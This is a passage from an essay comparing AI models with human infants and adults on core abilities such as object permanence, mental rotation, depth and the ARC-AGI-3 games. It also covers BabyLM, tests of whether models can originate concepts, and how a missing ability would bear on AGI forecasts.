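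LEVANTE-bench also uses tasks that existed before the comparison with AI. Tan and colleagues tested GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and 19 smaller open models on it. The large models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, but even the best struggled with matrix reasoning. Every model was close to chance on mental rotation, where a child sees a shape and has to say which of two others is the same shape rotated rather than its mirror image.

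The models were strong on vocabulary, a standard part of IQ tests, but weak on matrix reasoning, one of the best-known IQ tasks, and on mental rotation, a classic measure of differences in spatial ability. These results don't fit the expectation that AI will do well on IQ-type tasks and badly on what everyone can do. Whether the models could reach the answer through words seems to have mattered more than whether the task is used to rank people.

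The result also counts against the machine-testing claim, since a task that ranks people revealed a weakness in machines. To match a rotated shape, a person needs some idea that an object keeps its form when it turns, which Piaget thought the baby with the bottle had not yet learned. Adults all have this idea and differ only in how well they use it, but a machine might lack it entirely.

Kelly and colleagues found a similar reversal. Across 19 kinds of question, people's accuracy and models' accuracy correlated at −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. People found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, but these tasks were among the models' worst. The mathematics questions in LEVANTE-bench show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting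 the objects in a picture.

Later models would probably do better on LEVANTE-bench too. On HumanSightBench's questions about mirror images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50% and GPT-6 Astra scored 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at completing visual patterns in the Wechsler-style tests. Tan and colleagues mention that some specialised neural networks for vision are very good at mental rotation.

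### Impossible events and core knowledge

Several tests from 2025 come closer to the infant experiments. Quentin Garrido and colleagues trained a model called V-JEPA on ordinary videos to predict an abstract summary of the hidden parts, rather than every pixel. They then showed it pairs of films of events such as an object disappearing behind a screen. One film in each pair was physically possible and the other was impossible. The researchers measured how wrong the model's predictions were, much as developmental psychologists measure how long an infant looks. On the IntPhys test, V-JEPA's predictions were worse for the impossible film in about 98% of pairs. Models that answered in words were much closer to chance.

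Even a version trained on only a week of video did better than chance. So a machine can learn to expect that hidden objects continue to exist, without anyone building in that knowledge. This removes one reason for thinking infants couldn't learn it in the same way, though it doesn't show that they do. It also refutes the broadest form of the deficit claim, since at least one AI system had this expectation in early 2025.

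The expectation mostly didn't extend to the more complex and realistic scenes in IntPhys 2, which Florian Bordes and colleagues released later that year. Most models scored near 50%, about what guessing would produce, while people scored almost perfectly.

Another 2025 benchmark, CoreCognition, came from a group that included Luo, Li and Deng, who had written about growing AI like a child. It covers twelve abilities, from knowing that hidden objects persist to understanding what tools are for. The group tested 230 models and found that larger ones were clearly better at the more advanced abilities, but their advantage was smaller or absent on several of the basic ones. The group also made pairs of questions, one ordinary and one altered, that looked alike but had opposite answers. Many larger models passed the ordinary version and failed the altered one, as a model would if it had learned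 to associate a familiar scene with a familiar answer.

Scores from October 2026 on related abilities are higher but far from perfect. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 60% of the questions about hidden objects and invisible properties, 61% of those about what was causing an event, and 45% of those about people's beliefs, feelings and intentions. People scored between 89% and 97% in the broader categories that include these questions. However, the questions require much more than a four-month-old's knowledge. In one about hidden properties, the model has to decide which of several hot-air balloons still needs the most inflating. It could get this wrong and still expect a ball hidden behind a sofa to exist.

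### Failing a task without lacking the ability

Psychologists who study animals have often mistaken a failure to perform for a lack of ability. In experiments published in 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees begged for food about as often from a person with a bucket over their head as from one who could see them, so they seemed not to understand seeing. Four years later, Brian Hare and colleagues had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for two pieces of food, one of which the dominant animal couldn't see. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece. It apparently knew what its rival could see, and competing for food tested this better than begging from humans did.

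To test whether a failure comes from a missing ability, researchers change everything else about the task and check whether the failure persists. Humanity's First Exam allows this check because each question comes in a set of four versions. A model that lacked a concept should tend to fail all four. But for the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the sets with any mistakes had mistakes in only one version. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one version, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three versions together produced only 11 wrong answers.

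We would expect this either if the models had the ability but something about one picture misled them, or if they relied on a shortcut that happened to work for three of the versions. Paired questions like those in CoreCognition make it easier to tell these explanations apart, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The wording of a task can also hide a model's ability. Before their main study, Tan and colleagues tried different ways of phrasing the tasks, and one very small model's mathematics score ranged from 28% to 57% depending on the wording. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed in 2024 that extra demands of this kind hurt small language models more than large ones, just as they hurt younger children more than older ones. The large models in LEVANTE-bench were limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3 Flash used about 4,000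 tokens of reasoning per question at its higher setting, so the limit in LEVANTE-bench may have kept it from answering some questions correctly.

Models don't always receive the same images or video as people, either. Guo and colleagues gave most models a video as a series of still frames, at most two per second, so a quick movement might not appear in any of them. When they raised the maximum number of frames from 10 to 500, GPT-6 Astra's score on the videos rose by 18 points. In HumanSightBench, the annotators could zoom in on the original images, whereas some models received resized copies.

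Guo and colleagues let several models use software tools to crop and enlarge the pictures. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 improved from 31% to 51%, so a large share of its failures had come from not looking closely enough. It typically took 72 steps to work out what a person grasps at a glance. Across four combinations of model and tools, the number of missed clues fell from 154 to 110.

One kind of mistake hardly changed, going from 102 cases to 101. Models often treat two things that overlap in a photograph as if they were lined up in space. Asked whether the T in a shop sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down, GPT-6 Astra said it would, because the two were "vertically aligned", but the T wasn't above the stop sign. Enlarging a flat picture doesn't add depth to it, but people can still judge depth in a photograph. Albert Yonas and colleagues found that infants begin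 to use the relevant clues between about five and seven months of age.

This weakness is the best candidate in these tests for a missing shared ability, because humans have the ability from infancy and the models still made mistakes when they could look again. But it could still be a problem with pictures. To check, researchers could show the models each scene from a second angle. If the mistakes disappeared, it would mean that the models understand that things can be nearer or farther away but are bad at judging distance from a single photograph.

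## Whether AI can work out an unfamiliar world

A language model that correctly answers questions about hidden objects may have learned about them from sentences people wrote. Infants don't yet understand sentences when they learn that hidden objects still exist, so they must learn it another way. Using a concept is therefore a different ability from forming one from experience, and a model could be very good at using concepts but poor at forming them.

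### Ideas a mind originates and ideas it copies

Benson-Tilsen drew this distinction in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, his 2025 debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski. In his terms, a mind can originate an idea or copy it from someone else. A mind can originate an idea that other people have already had. For example, a child who works out what chairs are before learning the word has originated the concept. Anything truly new has to originate somewhere, so the new mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 involve some originality, though a new proof doesn't have to contain a new concept.

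Benson-Tilsen believes that language models and image generators don't learn the way the child does. To him, asking whether we are getting AGI means asking whether machines can originate ideas.

Demski agreed that language models mostly copy the concept of a chair from people, but he thought they could also originate a little. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model on example inputs and outputs of an unnamed function without showing it the code. The model could sometimes write the code. In another part of the study, a model learned only the distances between an unnamed city and some well-known ones, and could then identify the city as Paris.

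Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a label to a concept it already had, and that the labeling was not the important part. He is right about Paris, since the model was trained on a great deal of text about it. He is less clearly right about the function, because although the model had learned arithmetic and programming, those particular operations may never have appeared together in its training data.

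Demski said this felt like a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, in which people call an ability fundamental only because AI doesn't have it yet. He asked for concrete predictions and suggested a test of analogies, perhaps one like ARC-AGI.

### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet started the ARC-AGI series of tests. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a chess program that needed millions of practice games may be very skilled without being very intelligent. Russell's definition doesn't depend on how much practice an entity needed.

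The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. In the first two versions, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. AI models eventually did well on these. The foundation suspects this was partly because they had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving one puzzle, a Gemini model used the standard number codes for the colours, although nobody had given it the codes.

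The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player knows which actions are available and that the aim is to win, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

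The designers assumed only core knowledge, roughly in Spelke's sense: objects persist when something covers them, they can fall and bounce, one shape can be inside another, and some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers also tried to make the games unlike existing video games, and rejected levels that a player pressing keys at random would win more than once in 10,000 tries.

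### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. The human score doesn't mean that every person can solve every game.

The foundation tried out 414 possible games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people played each game, and it could enter the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level. Suppose that only one person in five can finish a certain game. The chance that at least two out of ten finish it is

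$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 0.62$$

So a game that defeats 80% of people would still qualify more often than not.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 games that anyone can play online. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. People succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. These games are easier than the ones the foundation keeps private. Some people probably gave up on games they could have solved. Half of all failed attempts in the study lasted less than six minutes, and participants earned only $5 for each game they finished, on top of more than $100 for attending.

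The games therefore require only knowledge that everyone shares, but not everyone can finish them. The foundation also dropped games that too few people could finish, so the selection favoured people. Failing one of these games would not by itself show that a model lacks something every human has.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

A model's score depends on how many moves it needs. If a typical person who finished a level took $h$ moves and the model takes $a$, then

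$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap that limits the credit for beating people. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. A model that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as a person, so a model that only just finished every level would score 4%.

In March 2026 no leading model got close to that. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. With scores this low, they must have left most of the levels unfinished.

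By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results are for 55 games that the public can't see.

The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, a little like H.M. playing with a notebook. In the other, OpenAI's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested both with different settings for how much the model reasons:

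| Reasoning setting | Notes only | Hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra kept its reasoning, it could work out nearly all the games, and the setting hardly mattered. Most of its failures with notes alone therefore seem to come from losing track of what it had already figured out.

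ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win with only its notes, and now reports both scores. The second set-up seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. But the software around a model can also contain human help. Researchers at Duke University built software around a few of the public games. When ARC Prize tried it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. OpenAI's software, by contrast, manages memory in general, and Astra did well across the whole set.

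Astra also learned the games in fewer moves than people. At the maximum setting, with its reasoning kept, it beat the median person on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer moves than models that could finish the games. The median covers only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. But the rules don't count thinking between moves, and people had no financial reason to save moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted.

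Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It made up a compact notation for each game, somewhat like algebra. One note contained "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P was the player's position and "empty" meant the player was carrying nothing. Another listed, in order, which mechanisms to lengthen and shorten.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. This resembles the way Gopnik thinks children learn, by forming a theory and checking it. The programs and notes are good evidence that Astra worked out how the games behave and didn't just find winning moves by trial and error.

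### What Astra brought to the games

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It points out that the games are small, that an action always has the same result in the same situation, and that each game has a fixed goal. The real world is much more complex and open-ended.

The games also can't show where Astra's concepts came from. It started with ideas learned from human data, and its notes and programs are full of them, including rotation, compass directions, mazes and patrols. The designers assumed that every player would already know about objects, space and agents. A player who had copied these concepts would do as well as one who had originated them. An infant has to acquire them, unless Spelke is right that evolution supplies them.

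So Astra can work out an unfamiliar world made of familiar kinds of parts. That supports Raemon's view that much of creativity consists of combining concepts. It also weakens Benson-Tilsen's claim, which Demski quoted in the debate, that a language model wouldn't pick up new analogies and create new concepts as quickly as humans do, even with further training. Astra picked up new rules in fewer moves than most players who succeeded. Whether it created any new concepts depends on what counts as one, because a rule such as "this button turns that arm" is new to the player but made of familiar parts.

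Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only experience within the game. Models and people differ enormously in their earlier experience. At the rate given earlier, a child hears about 90 million words from nearby adults in twenty years, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. A model like Astra may therefore be very efficient at learning a new game but very inefficient at acquiring the knowledge that makes this possible. People also have an uncounted advantage because evolution shaped their brains, and nobody knows how many words of text would be equivalent to it.

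### Training on as many words as a child hears

Some researchers have tried to remove this difference by giving models only as much data as a child gets. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on either 10 million words, which a child hears from nearby adults in about two years, or 100 million, which would take about 22 years. The organisers reported that the first year's winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, but the tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding.

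Demski said that BabyLM had changed his mind. He had believed that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, couldn't represent concepts as people do and had to memorise many separate cases instead. If so, he would have expected them to need far more text than a child hears to reach the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, but BabyLM models hadn't needed that much. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 is much worse than a person or a modern model. Demski answered that the teams had small budgets, and that a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level with the same amount of text.

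A model can learn grammar from this much text and still reason badly. In *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) gave two of the challenge's standard models 11 multiple-choice questions based on each of 19 experiments with children. In one well-known experiment, the child has to say where a girl will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. The model trained on 10 million words got 109 of the 209 questions right, and the one trained on 100 million got 112.

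Results on single tasks varied widely. On a task about working out causes, the model trained on less data got nine of the 11 questions right, while the one trained on more data got only two. Ten of the questions in each task were variants of the first, so a single misleading phrase could affect all 11. These models are also a poor stand-in for an infant because they had only read about the objects and people that an infant sees and touches.

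### Seeing what an infant sees

Video from cameras on children's heads comes closer to an infant's experience. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two types of vision-language model on 863 hours of such video and the accompanying speech. They tested whether the models could match words and sentences with pictures, choosing between two options each time.

| Training data | First type of model | Second type of model |
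|---|---|---|
| Infant head-camera video | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Captioned photographs, all captions mismatched | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The models learned almost nothing about words from the infants' video. Lin and colleagues think this is because speech seldom matches what the camera records, since adults often talk to a child about things that aren't in view. To test this explanation, they mismatched some of the photographs' captions, and the models did worse the more captions they mismatched. Children learn to talk even though the speech they hear matches what they see just as loosely, so the researchers conclude that current methods miss something. Their suggestions include having a model follow where people look and point, and connect words with events from a few moments earlier.

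The comparison with children is harsher on AI than it looks, because an infant is awake for 863 hours in about its first twelve weeks, and no twelve-week-old could pass this test either. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues had some success with much less data in 2024, when they trained a model on 61 hours of video from a single child. It chose the right picture for a word about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four pictures.

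The test also measures how well a model attaches words to concepts, which Benson-Tilsen considers the less important part of learning. Part of each model learned from images alone. After training on infant video, that part averaged about 44 out of 100 on vision tests such as recognising objects and judging depth. Guessing would score about 3, and a standard system trained on a large collection of selected images scored 60. So the models learned a good deal from infant video about how things look, but hardly any of the words for them.

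A different method achieved better results with nearly the same video. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict how a scene will change, using 868 hours of recordings from children aged about five months to five years. It performed competitively on a variety of visual tasks with leading systems that had labelled examples, although it had none.

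In the tests with impossible films described earlier, the version of V-JEPA that had seen only about a week of video (128 hours) picked out the impossible film in more than 70% of pairs. In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues reported that a model called PLATO could learn from as little as 28 hours of simulated video to expect objects to persist and stay solid. But they had given it the outline of every object, and versions that didn't represent objects separately learned much less. PLATO's results give some support to Spelke's view that a learner with built-in knowledge of objects needs less experience, although V-JEPA learned without such knowledge. The two models used different films, so their training hours aren't directly comparable.

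These video models are the best evidence that AI can originate something an infant learns, because nobody gave them sentences about objects to copy. Benson-Tilsen could object that predicting where a ball will reappear isn't the same as having a concept of a ball. Haith raised a similar objection about infants, and the question is still unsettled for both infants and models.

### Removing angular momentum

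Benson-Tilsen had proposed a more direct test in a discussion of his 2023 essay. Someone would train a language model on text that includes ordinary momentum and rotation but has everything about angular momentum removed. He would be surprised and impressed if the model could then answer questions about angular momentum correctly, given some examples and time to think. By contrast, he guessed that a model could easily learn to sort objects into a category like "red and smaller than a microwave", but that category contains no new idea.

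Angular momentum is the reason skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms. For a small object with momentum $\vec p$, at position $\vec r$ from some chosen point, it is

$$\vec L = \vec r \times \vec p$$

The symbol × stands for the cross product, whose size is the two lengths multiplied together and by the sine of the angle between them. If the only force $\vec F$ on the object points straight towards or away from the chosen point, as the Sun's pull on a planet does, then

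$$\frac{d\vec L}{dt} = \vec v \times \vec p + \vec r \times \vec F = 0$$

because the velocity $\vec v$ points the same way as the momentum, the force lies along $\vec r$, and the cross product of two parallel arrows is zero. Angular momentum therefore stays constant while the planet's speed and distance change. A model that looked for useful quantities in many problems about orbits and spinning objects would have a good reason to notice this one. Another participant in the discussion expected that a reasoning model would do so, and would have been surprised if it didn't.

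Benson-Tilsen later called his own example underspecified and confused. He had found that people worked on angular momentum in great detail well before anyone explicitly developed the cross product. This made it unclear whether the experimenters should also delete the cross product and every later idea that depends on angular momentum. He now thought that most concepts are spread over many people and periods, so it is hard to say where one begins.

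In 1609, for example, Johannes Kepler published the law that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The area swept per second is the planet's angular momentum divided by twice its mass, so the law is equivalent to saying that angular momentum is constant. If the experimenters left the law in, the model could get much of the idea from it, but if they took it out, the model would lack something that people had when they developed the concept.

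### Hidden algorithms and a missing zero

Other researchers have since suggested more general versions. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a trained model forget a result and everything that would reveal it, then checking whether the model can derive the result again. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that experts choose a historical breakthrough and give an AI only what people knew beforehand. They acknowledge that preparing such a dataset would be difficult.

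In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route through a network. They trained three fairly small language models to stop revealing anything about a particular algorithm. Each model then had to write a program to solve a problem at a speed that required that algorithm or one equally good. The model could run its code and try again if it failed.

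Without hints, all three models failed on nine of the algorithms in every attempt. Two models rediscovered Dijkstra's method in 56% and 88% of attempts, but none found Strassen's, a fast way to multiply matrices. With step-by-step hints, those two models solved every problem at least once. Even without the special training, blocking a model from writing an algorithm's name made it much less successful, which suggests that it relied heavily on recognising the problem.

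Zhao and colleagues treat their results as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because some knowledge of the algorithms probably remained. But the true limit could be higher. Training that rewards a model for not mentioning an algorithm might make it avoid promising ideas that lead to it, and step-by-step hints would hide this problem by pointing the model to those ideas. Much larger models might also do better. Mathematicians did not find Strassen's algorithm until 1969, so inventing it is hardly an ability all humans share.

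Keeping an idea out of the training data from the start is safer, and it is affordable for small models. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) did this with zero, training models the size of GPT-2 on sums with the digits 1 to 9. The training data included the symbol 0 only at the end of numbers, as in 5 + 5 = 10. The models then failed on test problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. They did not fail in this way when the researchers left out a different digit instead.

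After tens or hundreds of examples with zero, the models improved a lot. Those that had first learned English, from text without numerals or mathematical symbols, needed about half as many examples. This fits the theory that language helps children form new ideas about number. However, Zeng and colleagues point out that people took more than two thousand years to get from a symbol for an empty place to a definition of zero as a number. Failing to make the same step during a test therefore doesn't set a model apart from most people.

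### Models that know only the past

A third approach is to train a model only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest such models, Talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. That is less than a fiftieth of Llama 3's training data but still thousands of times what a person hears. Talkie can therefore be used to test whether a model can come up with a new idea, but not whether it can learn from little data.

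A model trained only on old text may still know about later events, because modern introductions, wrong dates and scanning errors can all let later information in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this by asking models about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model correctly recalls an event from after its cutoff, later information must have got into its training data.

So far, these models have produced little that looks like a discovery. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports on a very small model whose only astronomy came from texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. It sometimes wrote phrases about the Earth moving, but it didn't work out that the Earth goes round the Sun. A version without the astronomy texts wrote such phrases more often, so they were probably chance combinations of words.

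Another model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was first trained on text from before 1900. Its developers then trained it to explain observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't, such as radioactive decay, and it has learned to do this to some extent. But its developers chose which contradictions to show it and already knew how physicists had later resolved them, whereas the physicists of 1900 had to work out for themselves which ones mattered.

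*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way, as Einstein's relativity did compared with Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers replaced them. It still got relativity right every time, because it could recognise the formula even with different letters. The experiment used only one medium-sized model and five examples, two of them invented, but it suggests that a model can easily seem to judge a new idea when it is only remembering a famous one.

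If researchers invent the physics, they don't have to delete anything, and no textbook could contain the answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a test in which a model works out unfamiliar laws, states them, uses them to make predictions and then reviews its work. As with Astra's games, though, the model would still be using concepts it had learned from people, such as force, object and cause.

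## What a missing ability would mean for AI forecasts

People who forecast when AI will match humans often describe its progress in human terms. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (a timeline is an estimate of how soon AGI will arrive), Demski compared successive models with stages of education:

| Model | Date | Demski's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Primary school |
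| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Middle school |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | High school |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undergraduate, in every subject at once |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Graduate student, in every subject at once |

If AI keeps improving at its current pace, it will soon surpass the best people in every field. Demski said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it might stop there for a good reason, because the models learn mostly from what people have written and so could stall at about the level of the people who wrote it.

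Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had written it, but thought developers had already found ways past the limit. From 2022 they also trained models on people's ratings of answers, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. From 2024 they added problems whose answers a program can check, so a model can improve at them without human judgement.

This explains how AI could get past the last row of the table, but not whether the table measures the right thing. Someone who writes like a graduate student can also remember last week's lecture, notice that an experiment has gone wrong and work out what a colleague wants. If we infer from an AI's exam results that it can do a graduate student's work, we tacitly assume that it also has the other abilities a person with those results would have. Demski's own caveats show that this assumption can be false. GPT-4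 did very well on the mathematics part of the SAT but still made primary-school mistakes in arithmetic.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar inference from IQ. In *My AI Opinions* he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of office and other "knowledge work" jobs. He thinks AI is already smart enough in one sense, because it can answer quantum physics problems, "which require higher IQ than most knowledge work". People may need a higher IQ for those problems, but by the same reasoning Sanghi and Dowe's short program would have been smart enough for a job that requires an average IQ.

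Alexander's forecast depends on this remark less than it might seem. He says AI still gets confused, makes things up, doesn't act on its own initiative and often misjudges its situation. He expects these weaknesses to shrink about as fast as METR's time horizons grow, and gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One reason he gives for a later arrival is that AI could be unsuited to jobs in a way its other weaknesses currently hide. The lack of an ability that all humans share would be a problem of this kind.

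### How far apart people are

Forecasters also disagree about how much people differ in intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that the village idiot and Einstein belong at almost the same point on the scale, far above the chimpanzee, because all humans have nearly identical brains. He thought most of us instead imagine the village idiot near the chimpanzee at one end and Einstein at the other. On Yudkowsky's view, an AI that reached the village idiot's level would soon pass Einstein's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also argued that AI progress wouldn't stop at the human level.

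Yudkowsky applies the argument about shared abilities to the speed of progress. If these abilities make up most of intelligence, an AI that has them all has covered most of the distance to Einstein. But the prediction applies to an AI that has every ability the village idiot has. A model that does as well as Einstein on some exams but lacks one of those abilities doesn't fit anywhere on Yudkowsky's line.

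The research group AI Impacts thinks the human range is wide. In *The range of human intelligence*, it cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Machines also took a long time to cross the range in several games. Chess programs took roughly forty years to rise from a rating of 1300, a little above a beginner's, to the world champion's 2800. Draughts programs took about as long to get from the level of a respectable amateur to that of the best players, and Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range.

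Most of these examples are board games, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Language models have improved faster. On Demski's scale, they went from primary school to graduate school in under six years, which is much less than forty but not the near-instant jump that Yudkowsky's picture suggests.

Even if everyone agreed on how wide the range of human intelligence is, we might learn little from it about how hard intelligence is to build. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) illustrates this with a yard full of rocket cars. They look almost identical, but some do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely crawl because a part, such as the fuel tank, has broken. Fixing a slow car might take an afternoon, since it already contains nearly all the design work that goes into a fast one. A car being built from scratch contains none of that work, so its builder can't infer from the cars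 in the yard that once it crawls, it will soon be very fast.

Harmful mutations could affect people's brains much as the broken fuel tank affects the car. Each generation adds new mutations and natural selection removes some of the old ones. If a mutation arises in a gene with probability $\mu$ and lowers a carrier's number of surviving children by a fraction $s$, it settles at a frequency of about

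$$q \approx \frac{\mu}{s}$$

A mutation that arises once in 100,000 copies of a gene and leaves its carriers with 1% fewer children will end up in about one in 1,000 copies. Many such mutations together will make people differ in intelligence, however easy or hard it was for the brain to evolve. Grace concludes that these differences are poor evidence about how quickly engineers can get from a slow mind to a brilliant one.

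Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, accepts this explanation and adds another. He thinks we confuse how fast people learn with how much they have learned. Magnus Carlsen would easily beat Barnett at chess, but Carlsen has practised for hours a day since he was five. The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but it learned about 2,000 times more slowly, needing about 100 million games to reach his level when Lee had played about 50,000.

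Barnett first suggested that people with the same background and motivation learn at roughly equal rates. Readers objected that learning rates vary a lot and are closely related to $g$, and one pointed out that some people find it very hard to learn to add. Barnett then made the weaker claim that people differ less in how fast they learn than in how well they perform. This is more plausible, but it no longer gives much support to the idea that the human range is narrow.

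### The missing update

In his essay of 8 July 2023, Benson-Tilsen argues for a later AGI date because he suspects we don't yet have enough of the ideas needed to build it. He believes people will first build AGI by combining a number of important ideas about intelligence, such as gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. Each idea tends to depend on earlier ones, so hiring more researchers or buying more computers won't speed up their discovery very much. He also argues that failing to see what would prevent AGI doesn't mean it must be close, just as a bridge doesn't stay up merely because nothing is blocking it from staying up.

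Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. He described the figures as rough guesses and wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding people would need. Around the start of 2025, he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at about 20%. He later said that his median was "definitely at least after 2035" and that his views had changed little.

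The essay also describes a "missing update". When a language model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that it is more intelligent than they expected. But Benson-Tilsen thinks they should also conclude that the task requires less general intelligence than they had assumed.

Probability theory supports him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the next model a 10% chance of having human-like understanding, and is 90% sure that nothing without such understanding could write a good essay. Suppose too that these two questions are independent, and that the model will write a good essay if it has understanding or if essays don't require it. The chance of a good essay is then $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$. If the model does write one,

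$$P(\text{it understands}) = \frac{0.1}{0.19} \approx 0.53$$

$$P(\text{essays require understanding}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.19} \approx 0.47$$

The person should become much more willing to believe that the model understands, and much less sure that writing essays requires understanding. Someone who made only the first change would go on treating essays as proof of understanding. The calculation also doesn't support making only the second change and explaining away each new success.

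### Whether AI would need the ability

Even if AI lacks an ability that all humans share, that might not delay its development. At a live discussion between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, an audience member compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness Benson-Tilsen named, but there would always be another. Demski replied that AI developers can try again when they miss. He added that people don't have to fix everything themselves, because if AI gets good enough at the abilities that matter for AI research, it can "take the wheel" and fix the rest.

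A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay similarly argued that people rarely invent powerful new concepts, and that an AI that skilfully used existing ones might be able to improve itself. Alexander thinks forecasters can go on extrapolating even if language models never become AGI. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he predicts that if the current approach stops working, developers will spend a few months trying alternatives they already have, and progress will then continue from where it left off.

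Benson-Tilsen's answer was an example from programming. Suppose that one part of a program takes half the running time and two other parts take a quarter each. If a programmer speeds up the first part until it takes almost no time, the program runs about twice as fast, and speeding up that part again achieves practically nothing. More generally, if a share $s$ of research requires the missing ability and AI does the rest $k$ times as fast as people,

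$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

However large $k$ becomes, the speed-up can't exceed $1/s$. We can apply this to his median of 2075, which is 49 years from now, if we assume that the date reflects research still to be done at the pace of people working without AI:

| Share of research that requires the missing ability | Greatest possible speed-up | Time to do 49 years of research |
|---|---|---|
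| 50% | 2 times | 24.5 years |
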